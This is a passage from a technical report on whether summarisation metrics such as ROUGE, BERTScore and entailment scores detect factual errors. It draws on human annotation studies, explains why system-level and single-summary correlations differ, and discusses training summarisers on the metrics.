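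Koto and colleagues therefore scored each summary sentence against every sentence in the article, then averaged the best two scores for ROUGE and the best three for BERTScore. This raised the correlations, and ROUGE-1's correlation was twice as high as BERTScore's under BERTScore's recommended settings. BERTScore did better than ROUGE-1 only after they searched 19 language models for the best model and layer. They found that layer 10 of RoBERTa-base, a fairly small model, worked best.

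The correlation of 0.476 would probably be lower on new data, since Koto and colleagues chose the model and layer on the same summaries they used to measure it. They argue that choosing by average rank across the four systems makes a separate test set unnecessary, but all four systems were trained on XSum, and the researchers call for tests on other collections. Even at 0.476, the score accounts for about 23% of the variation in the human judgements. XSum may also favour the method, because systems trained on it often add material from outside the article, and an added name or claim tends to leave a sentence without a good match.

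Individual scores are also hard to interpret. A summary that copies the first sentence of an XSum article is necessarily faithful to the article, yet this method gives such summaries an average of 90.3 out of 100, because each score also includes the second and third best matches, which are weaker. The neural systems that Koto and colleagues tested on XSum scored between 85.2 and 86.6. These scores do not measure how many of the summaries contain a false statement.

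### One vector for a whole text

Sentence embeddings represent an entire text with a single vector, whereas BERTScore uses one for each token. The similarity of two texts is the cosine between their vectors, which is convenient for searching large collections. Each vector reflects the text's subject, style and length, so one false word may change it only slightly.

For *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) built 83,263 triplets, each with an original passage and two versions of it written by a language model. One version keeps the facts but rewrites the style, and the other keeps nearly all the wording but alters one fact. In one example, the altered copy replaces magnesium with beryllium. In 99.58% of the 8,327 triplets held out for testing, a small general-purpose embedding model rated the altered copy as closer to the original than the accurate rewrite was. The average similarity to the original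 was 0.992 for the altered copies and 0.827 for the accurate rewrites.

The rewrites averaged 574 words, while the originals and altered copies averaged only 116, which makes the comparison harsher. The altered copy's lead over the rewrite in the model's scores grew with the length of the rewrite. But even in the quarter of triplets with the least expansion, the altered copy scored 0.12 higher on average, so length explains only part of the result.

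Adeola then trained the model to place each rewrite closer to the original than the altered copy was. Average similarity rose to 0.982 for the rewrites and fell to 0.950 for the altered copies, so the rewrites now had the higher average. But the altered copy still scored higher in about 71% of individual triplets. The rewrites had the higher average because they scored much higher than the altered copies in the remaining triplets.

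The training also made the model worse at judging summaries. SummEval contains 1,600 summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, which experts rated for consistency with the article, among other qualities. Training lowered the Spearman correlation between these consistency ratings and the model's similarity score for summary and article from 0.206 to 0.020.

Adeola attributes the fall to the model penalising omissions. The accurate rewrites kept every fact in the original, so the model learned to treat a missing fact as a sign of a mismatch. Summaries, however, leave out most facts on purpose. Experts gave full marks for consistency to one summary of an article about Chelsea's interest in the footballer Yoshinori Muto, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 before training to 0.45 afterwards.

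Omission is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In another example, the score of a short, fully consistent summary about Leicester City rose from 0.54 to 0.94. The score of a summary that made false claims about drug use by a footballer named in the article also rose, from 0.41 to 0.89, apparently because it contained so many of the right names. These cases are hand-picked, but they suggest that the trained model responded to shared names as well as to missing facts.

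### Similarity runs both ways, support runs one way

The omission penalty reflects a problem that better vectors alone would not fix. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so comparing a with b gives the same number as comparing b with a, but support can hold in only one direction. "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" supports "A person is reaching up", but the second sentence doesn't support the first, because it gives no information about the shirt.

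Adeola describes this using sets. If F(T) is the set of facts that a text T expresses, a source S supports a summary Y when F(Y) ⊆ F(S), meaning every fact in the summary is also in the source. His training instead rewarded F(Y) = F(S). A good summary meets only the first condition. In a test on sentence pairs like the orange-shirt example, the gap in average similarity between supported and contradicted sentences shrank from 0.22 to 0.08 after training.

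BERTScore's F1 is also symmetric, because swapping the two texts just exchanges precision and recall. Precision alone is not symmetric. When calculated against the source, it measures how well each token in the summary matches a token in the source, and omissions from the summary don't lower it.

But precision still compares tokens rather than statements. The Ebola source mentions 2014 as well as 2019, so the false "2014" now has another "2014" to match. Greedy matching keeps only the highest similarity, so every additional year, name or "not" in the source can raise the match for a false word but never lower it, and a long news article contains many of them.

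## What human annotation shows about scores for individual summaries

When researchers plant an error in a summary, they leave the rest unchanged. System-written summaries also differ in wording, length and choice of content. To find out whether the scores still reflect accuracy, people have to check these summaries against their source documents and mark the errors.

### Hallucinations in XSum summaries

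Maynez and colleagues had people annotate 2,500 summaries of 500 XSum articles. Each article had its reference summary and one summary from each of four systems. The systems were See and colleagues' model, which can copy words from the article; the convolutional network that Narayan and colleagues published with XSum; a transformer trained from scratch; and a transformer initialised from BERT. The researchers left out a fifth system, built on an early GPT model, because of its low ROUGE and BERTScore results.

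Three trained annotators marked every span in each summary that the article did not support, and were told to ignore the summary's other qualities. A summary counts as hallucinated in the table only if all three marked the same word.

| | Average ROUGE-1 | Average BERTScore | Any hallucination | Intrinsic | Extrinsic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 30.0 | 74.3 | 75.3% | 19.9% | 63.3% |
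| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 75.2 | 78.5% | 17.7% | 71.5% |
| Transformer from scratch | 32.3 | 75.7 | 79.3% | 19.1% | 68.1% |
| Transformer from BERT | 38.4 | 78.9 | 73.1% | 16.9% | 64.1% |
| Reference summaries | – | – | 76.9% | 7.4% | 73.1% |

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination. These figures are conservative because all three annotators had to agree. At least one annotator apparently marked something in 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries (93%).

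The systems mostly made up the facts they added, whereas the journalists presumably added true ones. Three annotators checked each hallucinated system summary using Wikipedia and Google Search, and all three judged it true only 3% to 11% of the time, depending on the system. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) similarly reports that people more often add outside material deliberately, as context, while current language models more often fabricate it. On four automatic measures that check claims against outside sources, human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average than the models' summaries.

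A false summary can get a high ROUGE score on this collection. The copying model summarised the article about Zac Goldsmith as "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", followed by the meaningless "to elect a new Conservative MP". The summary gets his first name and party wrong, and he had not been elected, as the Conservatives had only just chosen him as their candidate. Yet its ROUGE-1 score is 45.7, compared with averages of 30.0 for the same model and 38.4 for the best system.

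The reference states that Goldsmith will contest the 2016 mayoral election for the Conservatives. It has 16 words and the false summary has 19. Eight of them match: "Goldsmith", "has", "been", "the" and "London", plus "elected", "mayor" and "Conservative" after stemming. The false summary's ROUGE-1 F1 is therefore 16/35, or 45.7 out of 100. Nobody could tell from that score alone that the summary was false, although ROUGE-1 ranked the best summary of this article first. That summary, written by the transformer initialised from BERT, was "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", which is faithful and scores 66.7.

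Maynez and colleagues then calculated the Spearman correlation between each metric and the annotations.

| Correlation with | Entailment | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.431 | 0.197 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.044 |
| Factuality | 0.264 | 0.125 | 0.116 | 0.095 | 0.113 | 0.027 |

The entailment score comes from a version of BERT that the researchers trained on pairs of sentences to judge whether one implies the other. They then used it to judge summaries against whole articles.

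As a rough guide, if scores and judgements both followed bell curves, these correlations would mean that ROUGE-1 picks the more faithful of two summaries about 57% of the time and the entailment score about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the source document doesn't guarantee a better result than ROUGE. The question-answering method, which generated questions from each summary and looked for the answers in the article, did worse.

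XSum may also be an unfair test of ROUGE and BERTScore, because comparing summaries with its references can raise scores for unsupported additions. If that were the main problem, both metrics should do much better on a collection with more faithful references.

### Seven kinds of error

Pagnoni and colleagues tested metrics for their FRANK benchmark on 2,250 summaries of 250 XSum articles and 250 CNN/DailyMail articles. Four systems summarised each XSum article, and five summarised each CNN/DailyMail article. The XSum summaries came from Maynez and colleagues' study, but different people annotated them for FRANK.

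Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence agreed with the article, and chose the type of error if they thought it didn't. The examples in the table all misreport the short text about Ebola vaccines.

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relationship | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Who or what the statement is about | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
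| Circumstance | A detail such as time or place | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | "They say", with no earlier mention of the scientists |
| Discourse link | The order or cause of events | Scientists run human trials before sequencing the virus's DNA |
| Out of article | The article doesn't contain the information | China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
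| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to check | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

In FRANK, 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail ones contained at least one error. The XSum rate is higher than Maynez and colleagues' figures for the same four systems, probably because FRANK required only a majority of annotators to agree. On CNN/DailyMail, the rate ranged from 23% for a system built on BERT to 74% for an early neural summariser. Wrong entities were common in both collections. The other main problem was unclear or wrong pronouns on CNN/DailyMail and information from outside the source article on XSum.

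Pagnoni and colleagues scored each summary by averaging the judgements of its sentences. They then calculated partial correlations, which remove the effect of differences between systems and between collections. The table gives the Pearson correlations.

| Metric | Compares the summary with | All summaries | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Reference | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-1 | Reference | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
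| ROUGE-L | Reference | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore recall | Source | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERTScore precision | Source | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| FactCC | Source | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.07 |

ROUGE-1 did slightly worse on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, so XSum's faulty references can't be the main reason for the low correlations. With 2,250 summaries, even a correlation of 0.10 is statistically significant, but 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in human judgements. The annotations seem fairly reliable, which matters because careless annotation can also lower a correlation. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on whether a sentence was factual, and the majority agreed closely with an expert on a sample of 201 sentences.

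BERTScore's precision did about twice as well as ROUGE-1, but it compared each summary with the article. The table doesn't separate the effect of using the article from the effect of BERTScore's vectors. Precision also did better than recall, which penalises omissions. FactCC, a classifier trained to detect planted errors, had a lower Pearson correlation than BERTScore precision but a higher Spearman correlation (0.30 against 0.24). No metric in the study was close to reliable for checking a single summary.

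To see which errors each metric detected, Pagnoni and colleagues left out one group of errors at a time and recalculated the correlations. If a metric's correlation fell when a group was left out, the metric had been detecting errors in that group. ROUGE-L mainly detected statements that readers can't verify, a group made up of out-of-article and grammar errors. Its correlation improved when wrong relations, entities and circumstances were left out, and it barely detected pronoun and discourse errors. BERTScore's higher correlation also came mainly from detecting out-of-article and grammar errors, and it did poorly on wrong relations, entities and circumstances.

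*Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2022) classes the first five error types in the list as intrinsic and out-of-article errors as extrinsic. Under this classification, ROUGE-L and BERTScore give some indication of extrinsic hallucinations but very little of intrinsic ones, which is consistent with how both metrics are calculated.

Even the correlation with extrinsic hallucinations may be weaker than it looks, because the same group includes garbled sentences. The older neural networks in the study produced more of these, and current language models rarely write them. If garbled sentences account for part of the correlation, that part won't carry over to current models.

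### Summaries by large language models

The systems in both studies date from 2020 or earlier. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with six language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two older summarisers. The eight models summarised 150 documents of six kinds, and three crowd workers checked each sentence. Between 83.5% and 89.4% of each language model's English sentences were faithful, compared with 77.6% for BART, one of the older summarisers. The typical summary had more than four sentences, so many summaries by language models would still have contained an error.

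Min and colleagues compared the English summaries with references for five of the six kinds of document. The sixth, conversations about bookings, had none. The table gives Pearson correlations over the summaries of each kind of document.

| | News | Medical papers | Government reports | Meetings | Interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 and faithfulness | −0.16 | 0.35 | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.06 |
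| ROUGE-L and faithfulness | −0.24 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.18 |
| BERTScore and faithfulness | −0.10 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| ROUGE-1 and conciseness | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

On news, which the earlier studies covered, all three metrics tended to give slightly higher scores to less faithful summaries. ROUGE-1 did better on medical papers and government reports, but ROUGE-L and BERTScore did not. Min and colleagues don't mark any of the correlations with faithfulness as statistically significant. ROUGE-1's better results may still be real, because *UniSumEval* (2024), an earlier benchmark from an overlapping team, found a similar pattern. Similarity metrics generally did much worse than one evaluator based on a language model, but they did about as well on these two kinds of document.

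The last row of the table suggests that ROUGE-1 tracks conciseness, defined here as the share of a summary's sentences that contain at least one key fact from the document. A summary that concentrates on the main points tends to share words with a reference that does the same. *SAUCE* (2026), a paper on checking summaries of conversations, cites earlier research for the similar point that ROUGE and BERTScore measure whether a summary covers the right topics, not whether it gets the facts right.

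Min and colleagues also tested FineSurE, which prompts a language model to check each sentence against the source document. Their tables give conflicting figures for it, but none of its correlations with faithfulness in English is below 0.42. The comparison may favour language models somewhat, because before judging each sentence, the annotators saw arguments for and against it written by Llama 3.1, along with a tentative verdict. Such help can mislead people. In *UniSumEval*, annotators saw only one model's view. When two experts rechecked a sample of those annotations, 95% of the mistakes matched what the model had suggested. The experts found far fewer mistakes in Min and colleagues' newer annotations.

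*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach*, a pilot study, found that BERTScore correlated much better with expert opinions than a language-model judge did. However, the experts' criteria included completeness, relevance, redundancy and coherence, so the result is weak evidence about whether BERTScore detects factual errors.

Entailment scores, which did best in Maynez and colleagues' study, have also had mixed results on newer summaries. *Faithful by Design* (2026) tested them on clinical trial summaries written by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across 51 annotated pairs, the best entailment measure had a Spearman correlation of 0.304 with human faithfulness scores. With so few pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.53. Correlations were weakest for unsupported claims, which are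 the most important errors for a faithfulness check to catch.

Researchers also use ROUGE-L in question answering, where they often count an answer as hallucinated if its score against a reference answer is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compared ROUGE-L with human judgements of 200 answers from a language model. Agreement with the human judgements was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for a language model used as a judge. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below the threshold whether or not they were correct.

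The 200 answers were chosen to include many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so 0.142 probably understates how well ROUGE-L does on ordinary answers. In a larger test that treated the judge's verdicts as correct, ROUGE scored a right answer above a wrong one 83% to 88% of the time, and it beat BERTScore. Word overlap is a much better sign of correctness when the reference is only a few words long and contains the answer than it is in a summary.

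### Where word overlap tracks hallucinations

Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, found much stronger correlations for simple word counting. They used data from the travel site trivago to study hotel highlights, which are short promotional summaries of a hotel written by a language model. For each of 120 highlights, about 20 people had judged whether the text contained a hallucination. The researchers compared each metric with the share of people who found one. A useful metric should correlate negatively with that share, because higher scores should go with fewer hallucinations.

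Two people marked specific errors in a second set of 496 highlights. "Non-checkable" means the description doesn't contain the information. "Misleading" means the highlight takes something out of context, and "incorrect" means it contradicts the description or makes a severe mistake, such as naming the wrong airport.

| Metric | Share of people finding a hallucination | Non-checkable | Misleading | Incorrect |
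|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | −0.63 | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Overlap of names | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.10 |
| ROUGE-L recall | −0.56 | −0.18 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.58 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.02 |
| Entailment | −0.67 | −0.23 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

All of these metrics compare the highlight with the hotel's description, which is the source document. There are no reference summaries, because the aim is to produce about ten different highlights for each hotel instead of one ideal summary. The correlation of −0.63 therefore doesn't contradict the low correlations for ROUGE in the studies of news summaries, which compared summaries with references.

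A summary can become more like the reference by moving away from the source article. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025), the human references had far lower word overlap with their articles than any of the models' summaries did. People reword the article and bring in their own knowledge when they summarise it.

Comparing summaries with the source is only part of the explanation, since ROUGE-1's correlation was close to zero when Koto and colleagues compared XSum summaries with whole articles. The word-overlap measure for the hotels counts how much of the highlight appears in the description, so it doesn't penalise omissions as ROUGE-1 does.

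The type of hallucination probably matters too. One highlight for a hotel in Dubai mentioned views across the Hudson River to New Jersey. This is an extreme case, which the researchers used to check whether annotators were paying attention, but word overlap works well on errors like this because the false details add words that aren't in the description. A highlight is also so short that a few such words make up a large part of it. Averaging about 20 opinions also removes much of the noise in human judgement, which makes a high correlation easier to reach than with three annotators.

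Similarity to the source works better on some datasets than on others. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, tested BERTScore in this way on chatbot replies and answers to questions, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.50. BERTScore got 0.83 on one collection of answers but only 0.43 on one collection of replies. It got about 0.70 on two other collections of replies, but at its best threshold it labelled every reply in them a hallucination, and it was often right only because most of them were.

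The correlations for the second set of hotel highlights are much lower, partly because the annotation was poor. Only 24% of the crowd workers passed the attention checks, and trivago's experts found that 32 of the 60 marked errors they reviewed were not errors. Correlations near zero on such data are weak evidence that a metric fails. Even so, word overlap and entailment did best on non-checkable information, much as ROUGE-L and BERTScore did best on added material in FRANK. The weak result for incorrect information also fits the Ebola example, where the summary with the wrong year had perfect word overlap with its source.

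The experts also estimated how much each error would matter to the business. Incorrect information most often had the more serious consequences, such as complaints from guests. Non-checkable information came second.

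## Why agreement across systems does not carry over to single outputs

ROUGE-1 poorly predicts whether a single XSum summary is faithful, but the system with the highest average ROUGE-1 score in Maynez and colleagues' study was also the most faithful. This can happen because random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out in averages. A metric's agreement with human judges therefore depends heavily on what researchers average before measuring that agreement.

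### Three levels of correlation

Suppose N systems each summarise the same M documents. Let xᵢⱼ be the metric's score for system i's summary of document j, and zᵢⱼ the human score. Let x̄ᵢ and z̄ᵢ be system i's average scores over all M documents. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives formulas for the first two measures below and mentions the third as an alternative.

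- System-level correlation = corr(x̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ), calculated over the N systems.
- Summary-level correlation = (1/M) × Σⱼ corr(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ), where each correlation covers the N summaries of one document.
- Pooled correlation = corr(xᵢⱼ, zᵢⱼ), calculated over all N × M summaries at once.

Here "corr" can be Pearson, Spearman or Kendall correlation. Kendall correlation is the share of pairs that the metric and the human judges rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. If there are no ties, a value of 0.5 means they agree on 75% of pairs.

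With 16 systems and 100 documents, pooled correlation uses 1,600 points and system-level correlation only 16, so system-level figures are often imprecise. On SummEval, a set of expert-rated CNN/DailyMail summaries, Deutsch and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the system-level Kendall correlation of ROUGE-2. A correlation of 0.84 would mean that ROUGE-2 ranks about 8% of system pairs wrongly, while −0.09 would mean that it ranks more than half of them wrongly.

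None of the three measures shows whether a metric scores a system's better summaries above its worse ones. Even summary-level correlation compares summaries by different systems, so a metric can do well on it just by giving higher scores to the stronger systems.

### A model of quality and noise

A simple statistical model shows how far apart the levels can be. Each system has a true quality, s, which varies between systems with a variance of 1. Every summary gets two scores:

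- Human score = s + e
- Metric score = s + f

The noise terms e and f each have a variance of 9 and are independent of each other. Averaging over n summaries leaves s unchanged and divides the variance of the noise by n. The covariance of the two averages is 1, which is the variance of s, and each average has a variance of 1 + 9/n. Therefore:

correlation = 1 ÷ (1 + 9/n) = n ÷ (n + 9)

| What the correlation covers | Variance from quality | Variance from noise | Correlation |
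|---|---|---|---|
| Averages of 1,000 summaries per system | 1 | 0.009 | 0.99 |
| Averages of 100 summaries per system | 1 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Averages of 10 summaries per system | 1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| Single summaries from all systems, pooled | 1 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Single summaries from one system | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Summary-level correlation is also about 0.10 here, because it compares single summaries by different systems. Within one system, s is the same for every summary. Only the two unrelated noise terms vary, so the correlation is zero. A metric with a system-level correlation of 0.92 can therefore be useless for choosing between two summaries by the same system.

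If the noise is normally distributed, the same model also gives the probability that the metric ranks a pair correctly. When two systems differ by 1 in true quality, the better system has the higher average metric score over 100 summaries about 99% of the time. With one summary from each system, the better system's summary scores higher only 59% of the time. With two summaries from the same system, the one people prefer scores higher 50% of the time, the same as chance.

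### Published results at different levels

*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) reports a similar gap in tests of its own metric, QAEval. QAEval generates questions from the reference summary and measures how many can be answered correctly from the generated summary. An earlier metric, APES, is similar but uses only questions about names. The table gives Pearson correlations with human ratings of content for SummEval and for TAC 2008, part of the evaluation series that succeeded DUC.

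| | TAC 2008, system-level | TAC 2008, summary-level | SummEval, system-level | SummEval, summary-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAEval, exact answers | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| APES | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

QAEval ranked systems better than ROUGE-1 on both datasets but did worse on individual summaries. On TAC 2008, its system-level correlation was higher than the 0.90 of the Pyramid method, in which people match the content of summaries by hand. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that averaging explains the difference. QAEval's software often misjudges answers, and a summary's score depends on about 110 questions, while a system's depends on more than 5,000.

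Averaging helped ROUGE-1 much less than the statistical model predicts. If the noise is set to give a summary-level correlation of 0.28, the model predicts a system-level correlation of about 0.97 for averages of 100 summaries. The actual correlation on SummEval was 0.61. One likely reason is that ROUGE-1 consistently scores some systems higher than others of equal quality, and averaging can't remove an error shared by all of a system's summaries.

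*The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (Wei and Jia, 2021) measured this kind of bias by repeatedly resampling the SummEval data. A version of ROUGE that counts runs of four words disagreed with human judges 29.6% of the time about which of two systems was better. Bias accounted for almost all of this (29.4 percentage points), so scoring more summaries would hardly have helped. BERTScore disagreed 33.0% of the time, again almost entirely because of bias. The human scores averaged four qualities, only one of which was consistency with the article.

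Metrics did better in translation, where BERTScore disagreed with human judges on only 10.2% of system pairs. Wei and Jia calculated that BERTScore was as accurate as collecting 600 human judgements per system. Human judgements are noisy, so a slightly biased metric with little noise can rank systems more reliably than a small human study.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, calculated all three levels of correlation for the same summaries. The summaries came from 16 extractive systems, each run on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Copied sentences can still mislead, for example when "he" seems to refer to someone else because the previous sentence was left out. Annotators found at least one problem of this broad kind in 30.3% of the summaries. In the table, a positive Pearson correlation means higher scores went with fewer problems.

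| | Pooled | Summary-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| ROUGE-2 | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.71 |

FactCC's results are close to the pattern in the statistical model, with a high correlation across systems and a very low one across single summaries. ROUGE-2 had almost no pooled correlation with the annotations, but its system-level correlation was −0.71, meaning that it tended to give higher scores to systems with more problems. Two of the 16 systems selected extracts specifically to maximise ROUGE against the reference, and these two had the most problems. They probably account for much of the negative correlation, because the system-level Spearman correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was 0.14.

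### Four systems on XSum

The XSum study shows that comparing only a few systems can easily produce a strong correlation. In the next table, "faithful or factual" also includes summaries whose hallucinations all three annotators judged to be true.

| | Average ROUGE-1 | Faithful | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying model | 30.0 | 24.7% | 27.3% |
| Convolutional network | 30.9 | 21.5% | 26.9% |
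| Transformer from scratch | 32.3 | 20.7% | 25.3% |
| Transformer from BERT | 38.4 | 26.9% | 34.7% |

Across the four systems, average ROUGE-1 has a Pearson correlation of about 0.64 with the share of faithful summaries and 0.90 with the share that are faithful or factual. These figures were calculated for this report from the published averages. Both are far higher than the correlations below 0.2 that Maynez and colleagues found for individual summaries.

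The positive correlations are weak evidence because they come from only four systems, and they depend entirely on one of them, the transformer initialised from BERT. Without it, the correlations become about −0.89 and −0.98. Among the other three systems, a higher ROUGE-1 score always goes with a lower share of faithful summaries. ROUGE-1 therefore ranks only three of the six pairs of systems correctly, which is what guessing would achieve on average. The negative correlations are no more reliable than the positive ones, since Maynez and colleagues found no significant differences between those three systems in either ROUGE or factuality.

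The system that started from BERT was clearly ahead on ROUGE-1 and also produced the most faithful summaries. A large lead in ROUGE can therefore reflect a real improvement, but a lead of one or two points is much weaker evidence of one.

### Slopes that vanish within a system

Differences between systems can also inflate a pooled correlation. FRANK (Pagnoni et al.) plots human judgements of factuality against the scores of two faithfulness metrics, FactCC and FEQA, with one trend line for all the summaries and a separate line for each system on each collection. For both metrics, the overall line is much steeper than the separate ones. FEQA's separate lines are almost flat, so among summaries from the same system and collection, a higher FEQA score indicated almost nothing about factuality.

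The combination of system and collection is a confounder, a third factor that affects both metric scores and factual errors. XSum summaries contain errors far more often than CNN/DailyMail summaries, and are also shorter and reword their articles more. A metric that only gives low scores to short or heavily reworded summaries would therefore seem to detect errors when researchers pool the two collections.

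Pagnoni and colleagues recommend partial correlation as a remedy. It takes three steps:

1. Predict each summary's metric score using only its system and collection. The prediction is simply the average score of that group.
2. Do the same for the human scores.
3. Subtract the predictions from the actual scores and correlate what is left.

Each summary is then compared only with the average for the same system on the same collection. In the statistical model, subtracting the averages removes s and leaves the unrelated noise terms, so the partial correlation is zero. FEQA's partial correlation in FRANK was 0.00.

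ROUGE-1 had a partial correlation of 0.14, so unlike the metric in the statistical model, it carries a little information about which of a system's summaries are accurate. But some of this information may be about the articles rather than the summaries. If simpler articles lead to both higher ROUGE scores and fewer errors, the partial correlation rises, even if ROUGE can't be used to tell which of two summaries of the same article is more accurate.

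### Close competitors

The usual correlations overstate even how well ROUGE ranks systems in practice. Researchers calculate them across systems of very different quality, but mostly use ROUGE to compare a new system with a strong recent one. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) surveyed recent papers and found that the average reported improvement on CNN/DailyMail was 0.5 ROUGE-1 points. They then recalculated Kendall correlation using only pairs of systems within 0.5 points of each other. One of their datasets, REALSumm, contains human-scored CNN/DailyMail summaries by 25 systems.

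| ROUGE-1, system-level Kendall correlation | SummEval | REALSumm |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of systems | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs within 0.5 ROUGE-1 points | 0.08 | 0.00 |

If there are no ties, these figures mean that ROUGE-1 and the human judges agreed on about 73% and 87% of all pairs, but only 54% and 50% of the close ones. Most of the overall correlation came from easy pairs, which were often 5 to 10 points apart. BERTScore's correlation on SummEval also fell, from 0.77 for all pairs to 0.42 for the closest fifth.

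The human scores in this study measured whether summaries contained the important content, not whether they were faithful. Lin designed ROUGE to measure content, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on faithfulness when two systems are close.

Some of the fall would occur even with a perfect metric, because the human scores are averages over only 100 summaries per system and can put two nearly equal systems in the wrong order. The close comparisons on SummEval also involve only about 24 pairs. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge both problems and present the figures as the best estimates the available data allow.

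They also argue that ROUGE has been useful for long-term progress. Because the correlation across all systems is moderately positive, consistent gains in ROUGE over time will probably lead to better systems, even though some individual gains aren't real. They compare this to stochastic gradient descent, a method of training neural networks in which many noisy steps add up to progress. The argument depends on researchers raising scores by building better summarisers, and is much weaker if they train a model directly on the score.

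### From ranking systems to training one

Reinforcement learning compares a model's outputs with other outputs of the same model. In the family of methods called policy gradient, the model writes a summary y of document x, and the metric gives it a reward r(x, y). The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters in proportion to:

(r(x, y) − b(x)) × ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which to change the parameters to make y more likely. The baseline, b(x), estimates the reward the model usually gets for this document. Summaries that score above the baseline become more likely, and those below it less likely.

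The baseline can be the average reward of several of the model's summaries of the same document. It can also come from a second neural network, called a value function, that is trained to predict the reward. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which trained summarisers on people's preferences, used a value function.

Suppose a model writes four summaries of one article, with ROUGE-1 scores of 40, 36, 34 and 30. The baseline is their average, 35, so the algorithm uses the differences from it, which are +5, +1, −1 and −5. If a stronger model's four summaries of the article each scored 10 points higher, its baseline would be 45 and the differences would be the same, so the 10-point gap between the two systems has no effect on the training of either.

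Subtracting a baseline does not change this. The probabilities of all possible summaries always add to 1, so the average of ∇ log p(y | x) over the model's summaries is zero. Adding the same amount to every reward for a document therefore leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting a baseline only makes individual updates vary less.

In the statistical model, the reward for a summary is s + f. All the summaries come from one system, so s cancels and only differences in f remain. If some documents also get higher scores than others, that difference cancels too, because each summary is compared with a baseline for the same document. Training favours summaries with a high f, which is unrelated to the human score. The metric's system-level correlation of 0.92 comes entirely from s, so the metric provides no useful signal for training.

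Training a model on the metric can raise its average score without making it a better system. Systems with higher averages tend to be better, but that tendency depends on how they get their high scores. On XSum, starting from BERT seems to have made the transformer a better summariser in general, which raised both its ROUGE score and its faithfulness. In the statistical model, this corresponds to a higher s, which raises both the metric score and the human score. Training on the metric can instead raise f, which increases the metric score but leaves the human score unchanged.

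Within a system, a real metric's correlation with factuality is unlikely to be exactly zero, so training on the metric may bring some benefit. If the relationship is linear with a correlation of 0.14, a summary two standard deviations above the model's average on ROUGE-1 would be expected to be only 0.28 standard deviations above average on factuality. The relevant correlation for training is the one across several summaries of the same document by the same model. SummEval and FRANK can't be used to measure it because they contain only one summary per system for each document.

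*Learning to summarize from human feedback* provides the closest evidence. People compared pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post. When both summaries came from models trained to imitate human-written ones, ROUGE agreed with people's choices about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, or chance, while reward models trained on people's choices still agreed with them 62% of the time. This suggests that a metric's weak agreement with human judgement can disappear as the summarisation model improves. However, people were judging overall quality, so the result doesn't show how well ROUGE detects factual errors.

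## What happens when a model is trained to raise overlap scores

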